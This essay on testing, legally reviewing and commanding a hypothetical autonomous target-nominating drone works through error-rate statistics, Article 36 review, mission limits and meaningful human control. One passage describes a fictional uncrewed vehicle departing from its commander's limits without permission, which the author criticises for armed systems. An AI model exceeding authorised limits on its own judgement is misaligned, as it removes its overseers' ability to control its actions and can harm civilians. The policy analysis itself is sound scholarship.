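Suppose that testers want to show that the software nominates fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles. They present civilian vehicles one at a time and count an error whenever the software nominates one. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of completing n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The testers look for the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

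(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 300 clean trials, that is 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the error rate. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are not enough to establish that.

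| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong nominations per mission at that rate, with 400 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 40 |
| 300 | about 1% | 4 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 0.4 |
| 120,000 | about 0.0025% | 0.01 |

Even at an error rate of 0.1%, about one mission in three would include at least one wrong nomination, because the aircraft meets so many civilian vehicles. A government that would accept a wrong nomination in only one mission in a hundred would need about 120,000 trials without an error, which is more than any army is likely to run with real vehicles.

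A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers who see one need about 475 trials in total to support the same 1% claim. They can't discard the failed trial and restart the count. The hypothetical aircraft would probably fail such a test anyway, since software with a true error rate of 1% makes three errors in 300 trials on average. Testers would have to estimate its error rate instead. If they count 10 errors in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or errors on 2 to 7 civilian vehicles per mission.

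All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If testers photograph ten excavators thirty times each, the 300 pictures amount to something closer to ten trials, because software that identifies an excavator correctly in one picture will probably do so in the other 29. Ten trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of 26%.

The trials must also resemble the intended use. A 1% claim about tracked civilian machines needs 300 clean trials with tracked civilian machines. If planners want the same assurance for farmland and villages, by day and by night, in summer and in winter, the team needs 300 clean trials for each of the eight combinations, or 2,400 in total. Officials who write a broad purpose into the concept of operations therefore commit the team to a long test programme, even if they haven't budgeted for it.

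### Changed terrain, adapting enemies and new software

The bound applies only to the kinds of vehicle and place that the testers sampled. Even 3,000 error-free trials would not reveal the excavator problem if the testers drew them from the engineers' own images.

The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, records a disagreement over testing at the last session of the CCW's expert group. Australia and Mexico wanted the text under negotiation to mention "realistic" simulations, and Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", since testers may be able to establish performance by other means. A speaker for Utrecht University objected that negotiators had deleted the word "variable" before "environments". The speaker argued that without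 it, the text would allow tests in a narrow range of places unlike those where forces will use the weapon.

Of the objections, the excavator example supports Utrecht's. Simulation makes 120,000 trials affordable, but if the programmer never thought of excavators, all 120,000 will omit them. Testers can guard against this by repeating a few hundred of the simulated trials with real vehicles, chosen by someone who knows the region, and comparing the simulated and real errors for each type of vehicle.

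An enemy undermines the calculation by deliberately looking for errors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes how attackers can alter a school bus's appearance so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. Suppose that one vehicle in 10,000 carries markings that fool the aircraft. Testers who choose vehicles at random will probably not encounter one in 3,000 trials, but an enemy who discovers the markings can paint them on as many vehicles as they like. A test programme therefore also needs people who attack the system as an enemy would. The 3/n formula doesn't apply to their results, because they choose cases for their difficulty rather than at random.

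For statistical purposes, a software update produces a different weapon. Retraining that teaches a system to ignore excavators may also cause it to start nominating combine harvesters as targets. Error-free trials of the old version are evidence about the new one only if someone can show that the two behave alike. Software that keeps learning in the field is even harder to test, because it may change before a full test is finished. The AutoPractices toolkit asks officials to consider, before development begins, how long forces could use a system before it needs retesting.

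### Testing the operators together with the machine

The invented contract required that 9 in 10 trained operators be able to tell an armoured vehicle from an excavator on the video supplied. If 18 of 20 operators succeed in a trial, the observed share is 9 in 10, but the share among all trained operators could plausibly be as low as 70%. Even with no failures, it would take 29 operators to support the claim at the 95% level. An army with a dozen trained operators cannot run that test, and its testers should say so in their report.

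Testers also need to test the operators and the software together, because both may make the same mistakes. Suppose operators veto three in four wrong nominations. If that rate held for every kind of vehicle, the aircraft's 4 errors per mission would lead to an average of 1 attack on a civilian vehicle. But an excavator that looks armoured to the software may also look armoured to a tired operator with a grainy picture, so operators may let through most of the nominations they need to veto. Testers can measure this by planting wrong nominations in simulated missions. If they wait for the software to make its own mistakes, each operator may see too few for the testers to learn anything.

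Testers should measure how long the stop command takes with the radio jammed, not only on a quiet test range. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends that testing cover "how well human users can understand and interact with" a system, and it lists a decision not to deploy the system as a possible result.

### Why testers need independence

A supplier knows its product better than anyone else, but it also wants to sell it. Software with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If the supplier runs 14 such series and hands over only the best, it has an even chance of being able to give the ministry 300 error-free trials. Those results would be genuine, even though the software misses the requirement.

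Independent testers can prevent this by fixing the number of trials beforehand, choosing the vehicles themselves, withholding the pictures from the supplier and recording every run. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends continuous testing with independent audits. It advises governments that buy a system to run their own additional tests and to treat existing results, even an ally's, as only one consideration. An ally may well have tested the system on different terrain.

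Outside testers may not know about weak spots that the supplier's engineers found years ago. *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, Lieber Institute, 2025) points out that companies may hold extensive performance data, but that contracts and proprietary claims can stop them from sharing it. It makes sense for the supplier to explain the system and hand over the records that the contract secured, while the testers choose and score the trials. The testers also need some independence from the ministry's own project office, because an official whose promotion depends on delivery has much the same interest as the company. An auditor can check most of this from a test plan dated before the first trial and a complete log of the runs.

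### What Article 36 requires, and of whom

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on armed conflict, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances" (text in the ICRC's casebook). The duty applies while a state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a weapon, so a lawyer should see the invented aircraft while engineers can still change it. The treaty doesn't specify who carries out the review. According to Buchan, the reviewer may be a standing committee, a ministry official or even a commander with a legal adviser, so long as they have the legal expertise.

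More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but few are known to carry out reviews. Buchan cites a figure of fewer than 20, from a 2019 article in The Strategist, an Australian outlet. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) found that only "a very limited number" were known to have a formal review mechanism. SIPRI's compendium of national procedures covers nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands.

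These counts cover only known reviews, and governments tend to keep reviews secret, so the true number could be higher. The counts also don't match membership of the protocol. The United States and Israel have not joined it but do review weapons, the United States as a matter of policy. Ukraine said during the 2026 talks that some parties have no review procedure. A UN transcript shows that Türkiye, which has also not joined the protocol, accepted the group's paragraph on legal reviews on the understanding that each state conducts them according to its own obligations.

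Some governments compare how they review weapons. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) describes a 2015 forum where fourteen states compared their methods. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting that the Australian Defence Force convened in Sydney, with experts from eight states. Such exchanges can reveal how a country conducts reviews without disclosing its conclusions about a particular weapon, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether a particular review was done well.

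### The questions a lawyer works through

The lawyer first decides what the review covers. Buchan includes sensors and software that are critical to an attack. He treats Israel's air-defence system Iron Dome as a single weapon because it identifies and intercepts rockets in one continuous process. By that reasoning, the review of the invented aircraft covers its camera and recognition model as well as its missiles. He also thinks that states must review software that helps people find targets, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel, as a "means of warfare". The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so such software could escape review there. Goussac and Liivoja worry that arguing over these categories makes reviews less useful. They favour asking whether international law regulates any of a system's functions and, if so, whether forces can comply with that law when they use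 the system.

Next, the lawyer takes the weapon's normal or expected use and goes through the rules. Reviews have traditionally centred on treaties that ban or restrict particular weapons and on the general rules about means of warfare. Goussac and Liivoja explain that AI brings in the rules on how forces conduct attacks, and possibly human rights law, environmental law, the law of the sea and space law. For the invented aircraft, the work might look like this:

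| Question | Evidence the lawyer needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban or restrict this kind of weapon? | A full description of the aircraft and its missiles | Engineers |
| Would it cause needless suffering? | Data on blast, fragments and likely injuries | Weapons engineers and doctors |
| Can forces direct it at military objectives? | Error rates by vehicle type and terrain; the mix of vehicles expected in the search area | Testers and intelligence staff |
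| Can they foresee and limit harm to civilians? | Reach of the blast; record of staying inside the boundary | Testers |
| Can they call off an attack? | Time a veto takes, with and without jamming; how often operators catch planted errors | Human factors specialists |
| Does any other law apply? | Where forces intend to fly it, and over whose territory or waters | Planners |

No treaty sets a permissible error rate that the lawyer could compare with the testers' figure, so she has to know what the figure means. "The software clears 99% of civilian vehicles" and "18% of its nominations are civilian vehicles" describe the same aircraft on the same mission, but the first sounds much safer. She should also ask what the testers counted as an error. If a tank's crew has surrendered and is standing beside it with raised hands, the software will still nominate the tank, and the testers will count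 that as a success. A lawyer who joins the team only after the trials will find nothing about surrender in the results, because nobody measured it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether good results are enough without an explanation. Buchan worries that software may distinguish civilians from combatants very well in tests for reasons its developers can't explain, so that compliance is "more luck than judgement". *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) gives the example of a soldier who sees the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The soldier is right, but without good reason, because the group also helps combatants. Similarly, software that recognises armoured vehicles by their tracks can give correct answers without a good basis in any test that includes no tracked civilian machines.

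The 3,000 clean trials in representative conditions are good evidence as long as conditions stay the same, so "luck" is too strong a word for them. When conditions change, an explanation helps. If the lawyer knows that the software relies on tracks, she can forbid its use wherever farmers drive tracked machines. British diplomats said at the 2026 talks that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. They may be right, but the speaker for Utrecht University replied to similar doubts that the rules on proportionality and precautions presume an ability to foresee an attack's effects. A lawyer can hardly assess that ability without asking how the weapon works.

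### Approval, conditions or rejection

The lawyer may find that forces can lawfully use the weapon as planned, only under certain conditions, or not at all. Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the lawyer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, she may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use or to stable surroundings, or insist on direct human control throughout. If no such condition is technically possible or adequate, she should reject the weapon.

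She could reach a different answer for each configuration of the invented aircraft. In the first, it immediately attacks every vehicle it nominates. She might well reject this, because 4 wrong nominations would lead to 4 attacks on civilian vehicles. In the second, it attacks unless the operator objects within 60 seconds. She might accept this in daylight, over farmland, where nobody has reported tracked civilian machines. In the third, it waits for the operator's approval. This might need fewer conditions, but she would still want evidence that operators check each nomination before they approve it.

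A condition is useful only if somebody can tell whether it holds. An intelligence officer can check "no tracked civilian machines reported in the past 24 hours", but "stable surroundings" gives a commander little guidance. Buchan argues that reviews should inform commanders about how to use complex technology lawfully, so commanders need to receive the conditions along with the aircraft. Legal advisers will still have to help with each operation, since nobody could have reviewed a particular attack years in advance.

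Goussac and Liivoja add that if a review finds that using the weapon would be illegal, this should override all advice in favour of using it. Officials can still refuse a weapon whose use is found lawful on other grounds, such as cost, strategy or ethics.

### When a modified weapon has to come back

A weapon that changes after its review may need to be reviewed again. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS required a new review when a modification has "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. At the final session, Britain and Mozambique preferred "material" to "significant", and the British delegation said "material" was more familiar to people who review weapons.

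Buchan also uses the test of material change, and rejects the idea of reviewing AI weapons continuously throughout their lives. In his view, modifying defensive software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would require a new review, but making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel wouldn't. He adds that a state must review a weapon again when its own legal obligations change. A military lawyer wrote on an ICRC blog in 2016 that Belgium reviews existing weapons when a modification, such as adding an accessory, alters their function. Australia intends to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole lives, from inception to service.

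Buchan's examples are easy to judge because the effect of each change is obvious. When a recognition model is retrained, nobody knows whether the change is material until testers have compared the two versions. Testing therefore has to come before legal judgement, which suggests that the lawyer should decide, when she first approves the weapon, what will trigger retesting and another legal review. She might require testers to check every retrained model and send it to her if the error rate rises for any type of vehicle or if the software nominates a new type of target.

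Frequent changes to a weapon make legal review harder. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying AI to buying a service, because it changes repeatedly and so doesn't suit a review at one fixed point in the purchase. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes how the pace of innovation at the front in Ukraine strains American review policy. A unit that alters its drones between missions can't wait months for a committee to review them. Letting the commander and a legal adviser do the review on the spot would be quicker, but Buchan doubts that they could always find the technical expertise for an AI system there.

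### Technical training or mixed teams

One way to prepare for such reviews is to train lawyers in the technology. According to a 2017 SIPRI report that Buchan quotes, reviewers need "a good grasp of computer science, robotics, biotechnology and neuroscience". Few lawyers have that knowledge, and much of what they learned about AI would soon be out of date. Buchan writes that reviewers must be able to understand training processes, test results and technical specifications, but needn't be technology experts. In practice they have to work closely with people who know more, either on the review committee or as advisers. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews went further and called a multidisciplinary approach "essential".

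Mixed teams of lawyers and engineers seem a better basis for the review, because no course will enable a lawyer to analyse how a neural network works. But a team can fail if its members only answer each other's questions. If the lawyer asks how accurate the software is and the engineer replies "99%", neither has raised how it handles excavators or surrendering crews. The AutoPractices toolkit suggests involving lawyers, ethicists and operators in testing, and possibly combining tests with the legal review. The lawyer could then help define what counts as an error before the team measures the error rate.

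So the lawyer needs some training, but only in a narrow area. She should be able to ask which version the team tested, on which vehicles and in what places, who chose those vehicles and places, how many trials there were, and what share of nominations would be wrong in the expected search area. Engineers need to know enough law to recognise that a surrendered crew is a legal problem and to tell her about it.

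The arguments in Buchan and the toolkit rest on law and professional experience, which leaves open how much training is enough. A ministry could find out fairly cheaply by giving several review teams the same file on an invented weapon, with a flaw hidden in the test data, and seeing which teams notice. The flaw could be, for example, that 300 pictures all show the same ten machines.

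## The commander's decision to use the weapon

The aircraft reaches its unit with a file containing the engineers' note on their assumptions, the testers' error rates and the lawyer's conditions. None of them knew which valley the aircraft would search, or on what day. A commander has to decide that, and whether to use the aircraft at all. In her essay for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco calls the choice to use an autonomous weapon in a particular environment the most critical decision in operational planning, a stage she thinks gets too little attention. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues, on legal grounds, that the relevant question is when commanders must take greater care, not the technology as such.

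Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In a large force this can mean several people, such as the headquarters that assigns the valley and the officer whose unit launches the aircraft. In this section, the commander is whoever has the final say on the launch. Kwik, in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the commander's tasks must follow a fixed order. She cannot predict what the weapon will do until she understands it and its surroundings and has limited where and how it may act.

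### Comparing the valley with the tests

Her staff first compare the test conditions in the file with the conditions in the valley. If the testers flew only in dry weather and it is raining, she can't safely rely on the 1% figure. She can wait for the rain to stop, search somewhere else or use another weapon.

Kwik calls for knowledge of the system, its surroundings and how each affects the other. A tester may know that the software identifies targets by their tracks, and an intelligence officer may know that farmers are clearing ditches with excavators this week. Somebody has to put the two facts together to foresee that the aircraft could attack the excavators. Kwik also says that an attacker must take into account foreseeable enemy countermeasures against the weapon that could endanger civilians.

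The commander should also compare the aircraft with her other weapons, since the rule of precautions covers the choice of means. A missile team that can see each tank might make fewer mistakes, but would have to come within range of the tanks' guns. Trabucco lists a commander's willingness to accept risk to friendly troops among the factors in this choice, so the commander cannot base it on test reports alone.

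Next, an intelligence officer could report the number of civilian vehicles as "400", but "between 250 and 600, most likely 400" is more useful. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter on commanding autonomous systems, Devitt (2023) recommends ranges because they show commanders how much their staff know. She adds that commanders need to know which values within the range are likely. Uncertainty can make people delay, but according to research she cites, practice with uncertain information outside a crisis helps them decide faster during one.

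### Setting the mission limits

The commander can restrict the aircraft to an area, a period, a type of target and a number of attacks. To see what each limit achieves, let r be the number of civilian vehicles in the area for every armoured one. The software nominates 90% of armoured vehicles and 1% of civilian ones, so for each armoured vehicle it makes on average 0.9 correct nominations and 0.01 × r wrong ones. The share of nominations that are wrong is therefore:

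0.01r / (0.9 + 0.01r) = r / (90 + r)

With 400 civilian and 20 armoured vehicles, r is 20 and the share is 20/110, or 18%. Suppose that 360 of the civilian vehicles are on a main road and in a village at the edge of the valley. If the commander moves the boundary to exclude the road and the village, 40 civilian vehicles remain, r falls to 2, and the share drops to 2/92, or about 2%, without any improvement in the software. If the new boundary also excluded half the armoured vehicles, r would be 4 and the share about 4%, so she needs to know where both kinds of vehicle are.

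She can also use the formula in reverse. If her superiors accept at most 5% wrong nominations, r must stay below about 4.7. With 20 armoured vehicles, that allows about 94 civilian ones. The intelligence officer can check the civilian count against this limit before launch.

The table shows the average effect of each limit if nobody intervenes, so that every nomination leads to an attack. These averages hold if the aircraft finds vehicles at a steady pace and in no particular order.

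| Civilian vehicles in the area | Other limit | Attacks on armoured vehicles | Attacks on civilian vehicles | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | One hour | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| 40 | One hour | 18 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 400 | 20 minutes | 6 | 1.3 | 18% |
| 400 | One hour, at most 5 attacks | 4.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 40 | One hour, at most 5 attacks | 4.9 | 0.1 | 2% |

A cap on attacks leaves the share of errors unchanged and also spares most of the tanks. Its main use is to limit the damage if the other figures are wrong. If the valley contained the 40 tracked farm and building machines that the software confuses with armour, the aircraft would attack about 16 civilian vehicles without a cap, but only two or three with a cap of five. If the armoured column had left, however, a cap of five would achieve nothing, because the software would nominate only about four vehicles, all civilian.

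A shorter mission improves the share only if the valley might change in the meantime. Suppose that in any ten minutes there is a one-in-ten chance that the column leaves or a line of refugees arrives. The chance that the commander's information is still correct is then 0.9², or 81%, after 20 minutes and 0.9⁶, or 53%, after an hour. This time is measured from the last count of the vehicles, not from takeoff. If the count is already 40 minutes old at launch, the chance falls to 53% by the end of a 20-minute mission. An order that limits the flight to 20 minutes should therefore also limit the age of the count.

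### Why a low error share does not settle proportionality

The law sets no threshold for an acceptable error share, although 2% sounds acceptable. The figure counts vehicles, not the people in and around them. A wrong attack could destroy an empty tractor or a bus with 40 passengers, and the table would count either as one error. The figure also leaves out civilians killed when the aircraft correctly attacks a tank. If three of the tanks are parked in farmyards, the families there are in danger even when the software makes no mistakes.

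The table also does not include military advantage, which the commander has to weigh against the expected harm. Destroying five tanks that are about to overrun a field hospital may justify a risk that destroying five abandoned tanks would not, even though the software would nominate both groups at the same rate. Devitt says commanders have to make this judgement themselves. Courts have developed a standard for reviewing it, based on what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided.

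The commander also cannot use a favourable average to excuse a danger she knows about. If she learns that one of the 40 remaining civilian vehicles is an excavator digging out survivors of an earlier strike, she has to protect it, even though it hardly changes the 2%. She could exclude that field, postpone the flight or have the excavator's crew warned.

The figures still help her estimate how many mistakes to expect, and she can't weigh harm she has not estimated. She might also set a limit that concerns people directly, such as no attacks within 200 metres of a building. This would prevent attacks in the farmyards, but it would not protect a family sheltering behind a tank in an open field.

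### What a legal adviser can and cannot do

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Geneva Conventions and the protocol. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) discusses legal advice and weapon reviews together among the rules that limit these weapons. But the adviser considers this particular flight over this valley, while the weapon review covered every normal use of the aircraft and may have been done years ago.

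Article 82 leaves the decision with the commander and does not require a lawyer to approve each attack. The adviser can tell her whether the flight meets the reviewer's conditions, what the law protects in the valley and which precautions are feasible, but not how much a particular tank matters to the battle. He may ask what will happen if a tank crew surrenders, since the testers never measured that. If the aircraft would attack anyway, he can advise her to require an operator's approval for each strike.

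Lawyers also help to write the standing orders that govern such decisions. According to Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), researchers mainly at the US Army's laboratory, Army units draw up explicit rules of engagement, which military lawyers review and update. The paper describes how American forces nevertheless bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people. It attributes the mistake to inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to identify the target before the strike. The attack shows that carefully reviewed rules will not protect a building if the people applying them have the wrong facts, but it involved a crewed aircraft and so is not evidence about autonomous weapons.

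A small drone unit may not have a lawyer with it. Its headquarters could ask a lawyer to approve a standard set of limits in advance and require the unit to call the lawyer before departing from them. This saves time, but the unit must recognise when a flight is unusual. An officer who doesn't know that the software mistakes excavators for tanks won't think to call.

### What the commander has to know herself

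Trabucco argues in Just Security that commanders don't need to write code, just as nobody expects them to understand the physics of bullets. Specialists can supply the technical detail, but a commander must thoroughly understand the risks of the particular system. Devitt goes further and wants commanders of autonomous systems to know how their machines reason and under what conditions they stop, to think through complicated hypothetical situations, and to reason with probabilities.

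The two positions differ less than they seem to if "understanding the risks" includes understanding the error share. A commander who hears "99% accurate" and assumes that 99% of the attacks will hit tanks does not understand the aircraft's risks, even if she has many specialists. But she doesn't need to know how the model produces its outputs. The table suggests who should know what in the invented mission.

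| Subject | What advisers may supply | What the commander must know herself |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Test results and their statistical uncertainty | Which objects it confuses with armour, and that more civilian traffic means a larger share of wrong attacks |
| The valley | Counts of vehicles, maps, weather | How old the counts are and what could have changed since |
| The law | The rules that apply and the reviewer's conditions | Which conditions this flight depends on |
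| The target | Estimates of the enemy's strength and plans | Why destroying these vehicles matters enough to risk the expected harm |
| Stopping | The range and reliability of the radio link | Who can stop the aircraft, and what it does if nobody can reach it |

Devitt compares the commander to a patient who consents to treatment. A signed consent form may not be valid if doctors withheld important facts from the patient. Likewise, a commander who received only the information that suited somebody's agenda has not decided freely, and Devitt doubts that such a commander can be morally responsible for what follows. An adviser who wants the mission to go ahead could therefore undermine the commander's decision by leaving the excavators out of his briefing.

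Armies already have a way to find such gaps. In the confirmation briefing that Madison and colleagues describe, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent so that she can correct misunderstandings. Before launching an autonomous weapon, the commander could also say in her own words when the aircraft is likely to be wrong, and a tester or experienced operator could correct her. This might take five minutes. A note of what she said, with the counts and their times, would give investigators better evidence than a signature on a standard form.

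### Choosing a supervisor and the conditions for stopping

The commander also decides who will supervise the aircraft and which of its three configurations to use, which range from attacking at once to waiting for approval. Her choice should depend on what is still uncertain. If she trusts the vehicle count but doesn't know who is standing near the tanks, somebody has to look at each tank before the aircraft attacks it. She needs to give that person enough time and no competing duties. She also has to assign an intelligence officer to watch the column and say who may order a recall if she is unavailable.

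These people then explain their tasks back to her. Madison and colleagues use the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq to show what can happen otherwise. Marine units relied on radio instead of briefing each other face to face, misunderstandings followed, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake.

Stopping conditions, like the lawyer's conditions, have to refer to things people can observe. The commander could order a recall if the column leaves the valley, the civilian count passes 94, or the aircraft loses a camera.

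The commander can also use the operator's vetoes as a warning. Suppose she launches believing that the area contains 40 civilian vehicles, so she expects about 2% of nominations to be wrong. If she is right and the operator recognises every error, the operator will veto two or more of the first five nominations in fewer than one mission in 200. If the area contains 400 civilian vehicles, this will happen in more than one mission in five. Two vetoes in the first five nominations are therefore strong evidence that the information at launch was wrong, and a reason to recall the aircraft before anyone has worked out why.

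This rule assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the software's. The intelligence officer therefore needs to report on the valley from sources other than the aircraft's camera.

### The case for command instead of control

Some writers think that if the commander has done all of this well, her preparation could keep the aircraft's attacks under human authority even when nobody can contact it after launch. They prefer the term "meaningful human command" because command does not require anyone to direct each action.

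Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", based on the advance care directives used in medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used these to record the treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide. The control directive would cover periods when people can't intervene because a machine acts too fast, acts too slowly to hold their attention, or is out of contact. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, technical experts, simulation experts and experienced operators. In simulation, they would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones until people could follow and discuss each decision.

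The finished directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records the system must keep. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the actions the commander authorised. The commander who signs it would need detailed knowledge of the system, and her superiors would need a summary of its main decision points. Devitt says that if a particular use is justified, there ought to be a directive that explains why and lets others examine the reasoning. She does not claim that every autonomous weapon could be justified in this way.

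The strongest reason for such a document is that careful thought takes time. In a simulator, the commander and her lawyer can spend an afternoon deciding what the aircraft should do if a bus stops beside a tank, while an operator who meets the same bus in the valley may have 60 seconds to decide.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, start from the military practice of mission command. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she accepts, and her subordinates decide how to achieve it. She doesn't control every movement of a platoon, so Hepworth and colleagues see no reason for her to control every movement of a capable machine. They add that constant control depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to break, and loses the speed that armies want from autonomy. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes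 another existing military idea, the legal doctrine of command responsibility, as a model for defining human control.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to favour concealment over speed and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without permission. She approves when she learns of it later. They present the episode as disciplined initiative, the kind of independence an army would want from a good soldier.

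The detour seems sensible for an ambulance, but the same freedom would be alarming in an armed aircraft, because limits are most needed when nobody can enforce them by radio. Suppose the tanks drive out of the search area into the village while the radio is jammed. An aircraft designed to put the commander's purpose above her limits might follow them, and her later approval or disapproval would make no difference to the villagers.

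Devitt's proposal has the same name but differs here. She expects a machine to be unable to depart from the actions that people authorised, and counts this as an advantage over humans. Her version is safer for an armed aircraft. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the mutual trust behind mission command does not extend to machines, and rely instead on the commander's confidence in how the machine behaves. But confidence based on past performance is a weak reason to let a weapon exceed its limits, because the weapon will exceed them in situations that nobody foresaw.

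### When the valley changes after launch

Strict obedience doesn't solve the main problem with advance decisions, which is that circumstances can change after they are made. Devitt reports a wealth of evidence that care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that nobody discussed. She warns military planners to take this evidence seriously, but hopes that machines will do better because people can restrict what they do. However, the directives failed partly because circumstances no longer matched the document, not only because doctors disobeyed them. An aircraft that always obeyed would still carry out an outdated order.

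Her own example from the Falklands War of 1982 supports the same point. At Goose Green, she writes, a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Madison and colleagues add that the British had underestimated the Argentine defenders in their planning and struggled to judge their own progress during the battle. The British could at least change the plan once they saw it failing.

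Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* says that people find it harder to predict the effects of their decisions as those decisions move further from the use of force in time and space. The commander of the invented aircraft knows that it may attack up to five armoured vehicles in the valley, but not which ones it will attack or who will be beside them when it does.

Under Johannes Himmelreich's philosophical definition, a commander controls an outcome, such as an attack, if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without the order. She can also have this control over a probability, such as a 2% error rate. But she must have good reason to believe that the real situation resembles the one she planned for. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, which discusses the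 definition at length, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that she often will not have good reason to believe this on a crowded, fast-changing battlefield.

Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon, can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. A radar that stood alone in a field at launch may be next to a school when the weapon finds it, so the commander's original order could have an effect she would not have chosen.

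Amoroso and Tamburrini also report a more favourable answer from the philosopher Susanne Burri. She thinks that the danger of unlawful attacks is manageable if a conscientious commander uses the weapon only where she can identify conditions that make its attacks permissible. This works for a stretch of open sea where the only ships are the enemy's, and it could work for a 20-minute flight over an empty plain that somebody has just searched. It doesn't work for a valley with farms, because the commander can't establish at launch who will be near each tank. Limits set in advance can therefore amount to control, but only over what she can reliably foresee. In the valley, she controls the area and the maximum number of attacks, but unless somebody else judges the harm around each target, nobody does.

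Trabucco writes for the Modern War Institute that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, only that any weapon comply with existing rules. This doesn't help the commander much, because if proportionality depends on who is beside the tank, she must still either have someone look or confine the aircraft to places where the answer is already clear.

### Different control for different weapons

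Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that no single level of control suits every weapon. They criticise the Dutch government's earlier view that commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning an attack. They think this can work when people have already located the targets, but not when the weapon searches for new ones. They also reject a ban on all autonomy, which would prohibit defences against incoming shells and missiles, though few people object to these defences.

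They want human control to prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, keep somebody answerable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. The control required depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that learns, searches for a long time or acts in a swarm needs closer control because it is harder to predict. They propose making close control the default and letting states agree on exceptions.

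| Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve | For targets that people chose during planning, or for people and crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as some deserts and the high seas |
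| Software attacks unless a person vetoes | Possibly for purely defensive systems that attack objects, not people |
| Software attacks within limits set before launch | Not unless the area and time are so narrow that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human |

They support their caution about preset limits with the history of Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a "kill box", an area marked by its user. An early version worked only in this way, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. Crews could already choose the box carefully, but in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that also let a person select the target with a laser.

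The invented aircraft attacks crewed vehicles and searches for them itself, so their model would forbid the version that attacks unless the operator objects. Reducing the civilian vehicles from 400 to 40 would not change this, because some would still be there. The model would allow the version that waits for approval only in places without civilians. Over the valley, the software could only suggest targets for a person to choose from.

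This model is stricter than the law as Trabucco reads it. It has the same weakness as the label "in the loop", because its levels describe who acts but not how well. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize that formal power isn't enough, and they ask for training and for displays that explain what the machine is going to do. Every level has to include these requirements, or a commander could satisfy the model without improving any decisions.

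The model also differs from Hepworth and colleagues on what an aircraft may do when its radio fails. If a person must choose each target, an aircraft that loses contact has to stop attacking, but under mission command it could continue within the commander's intent. Jamming is common enough that the commander has to decide before launch which the aircraft will do. Over a valley with farms, she should keep the aircraft's default of flying home, even though the enemy can then end its mission with a jammer.

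## The operator's supervision of the weapon

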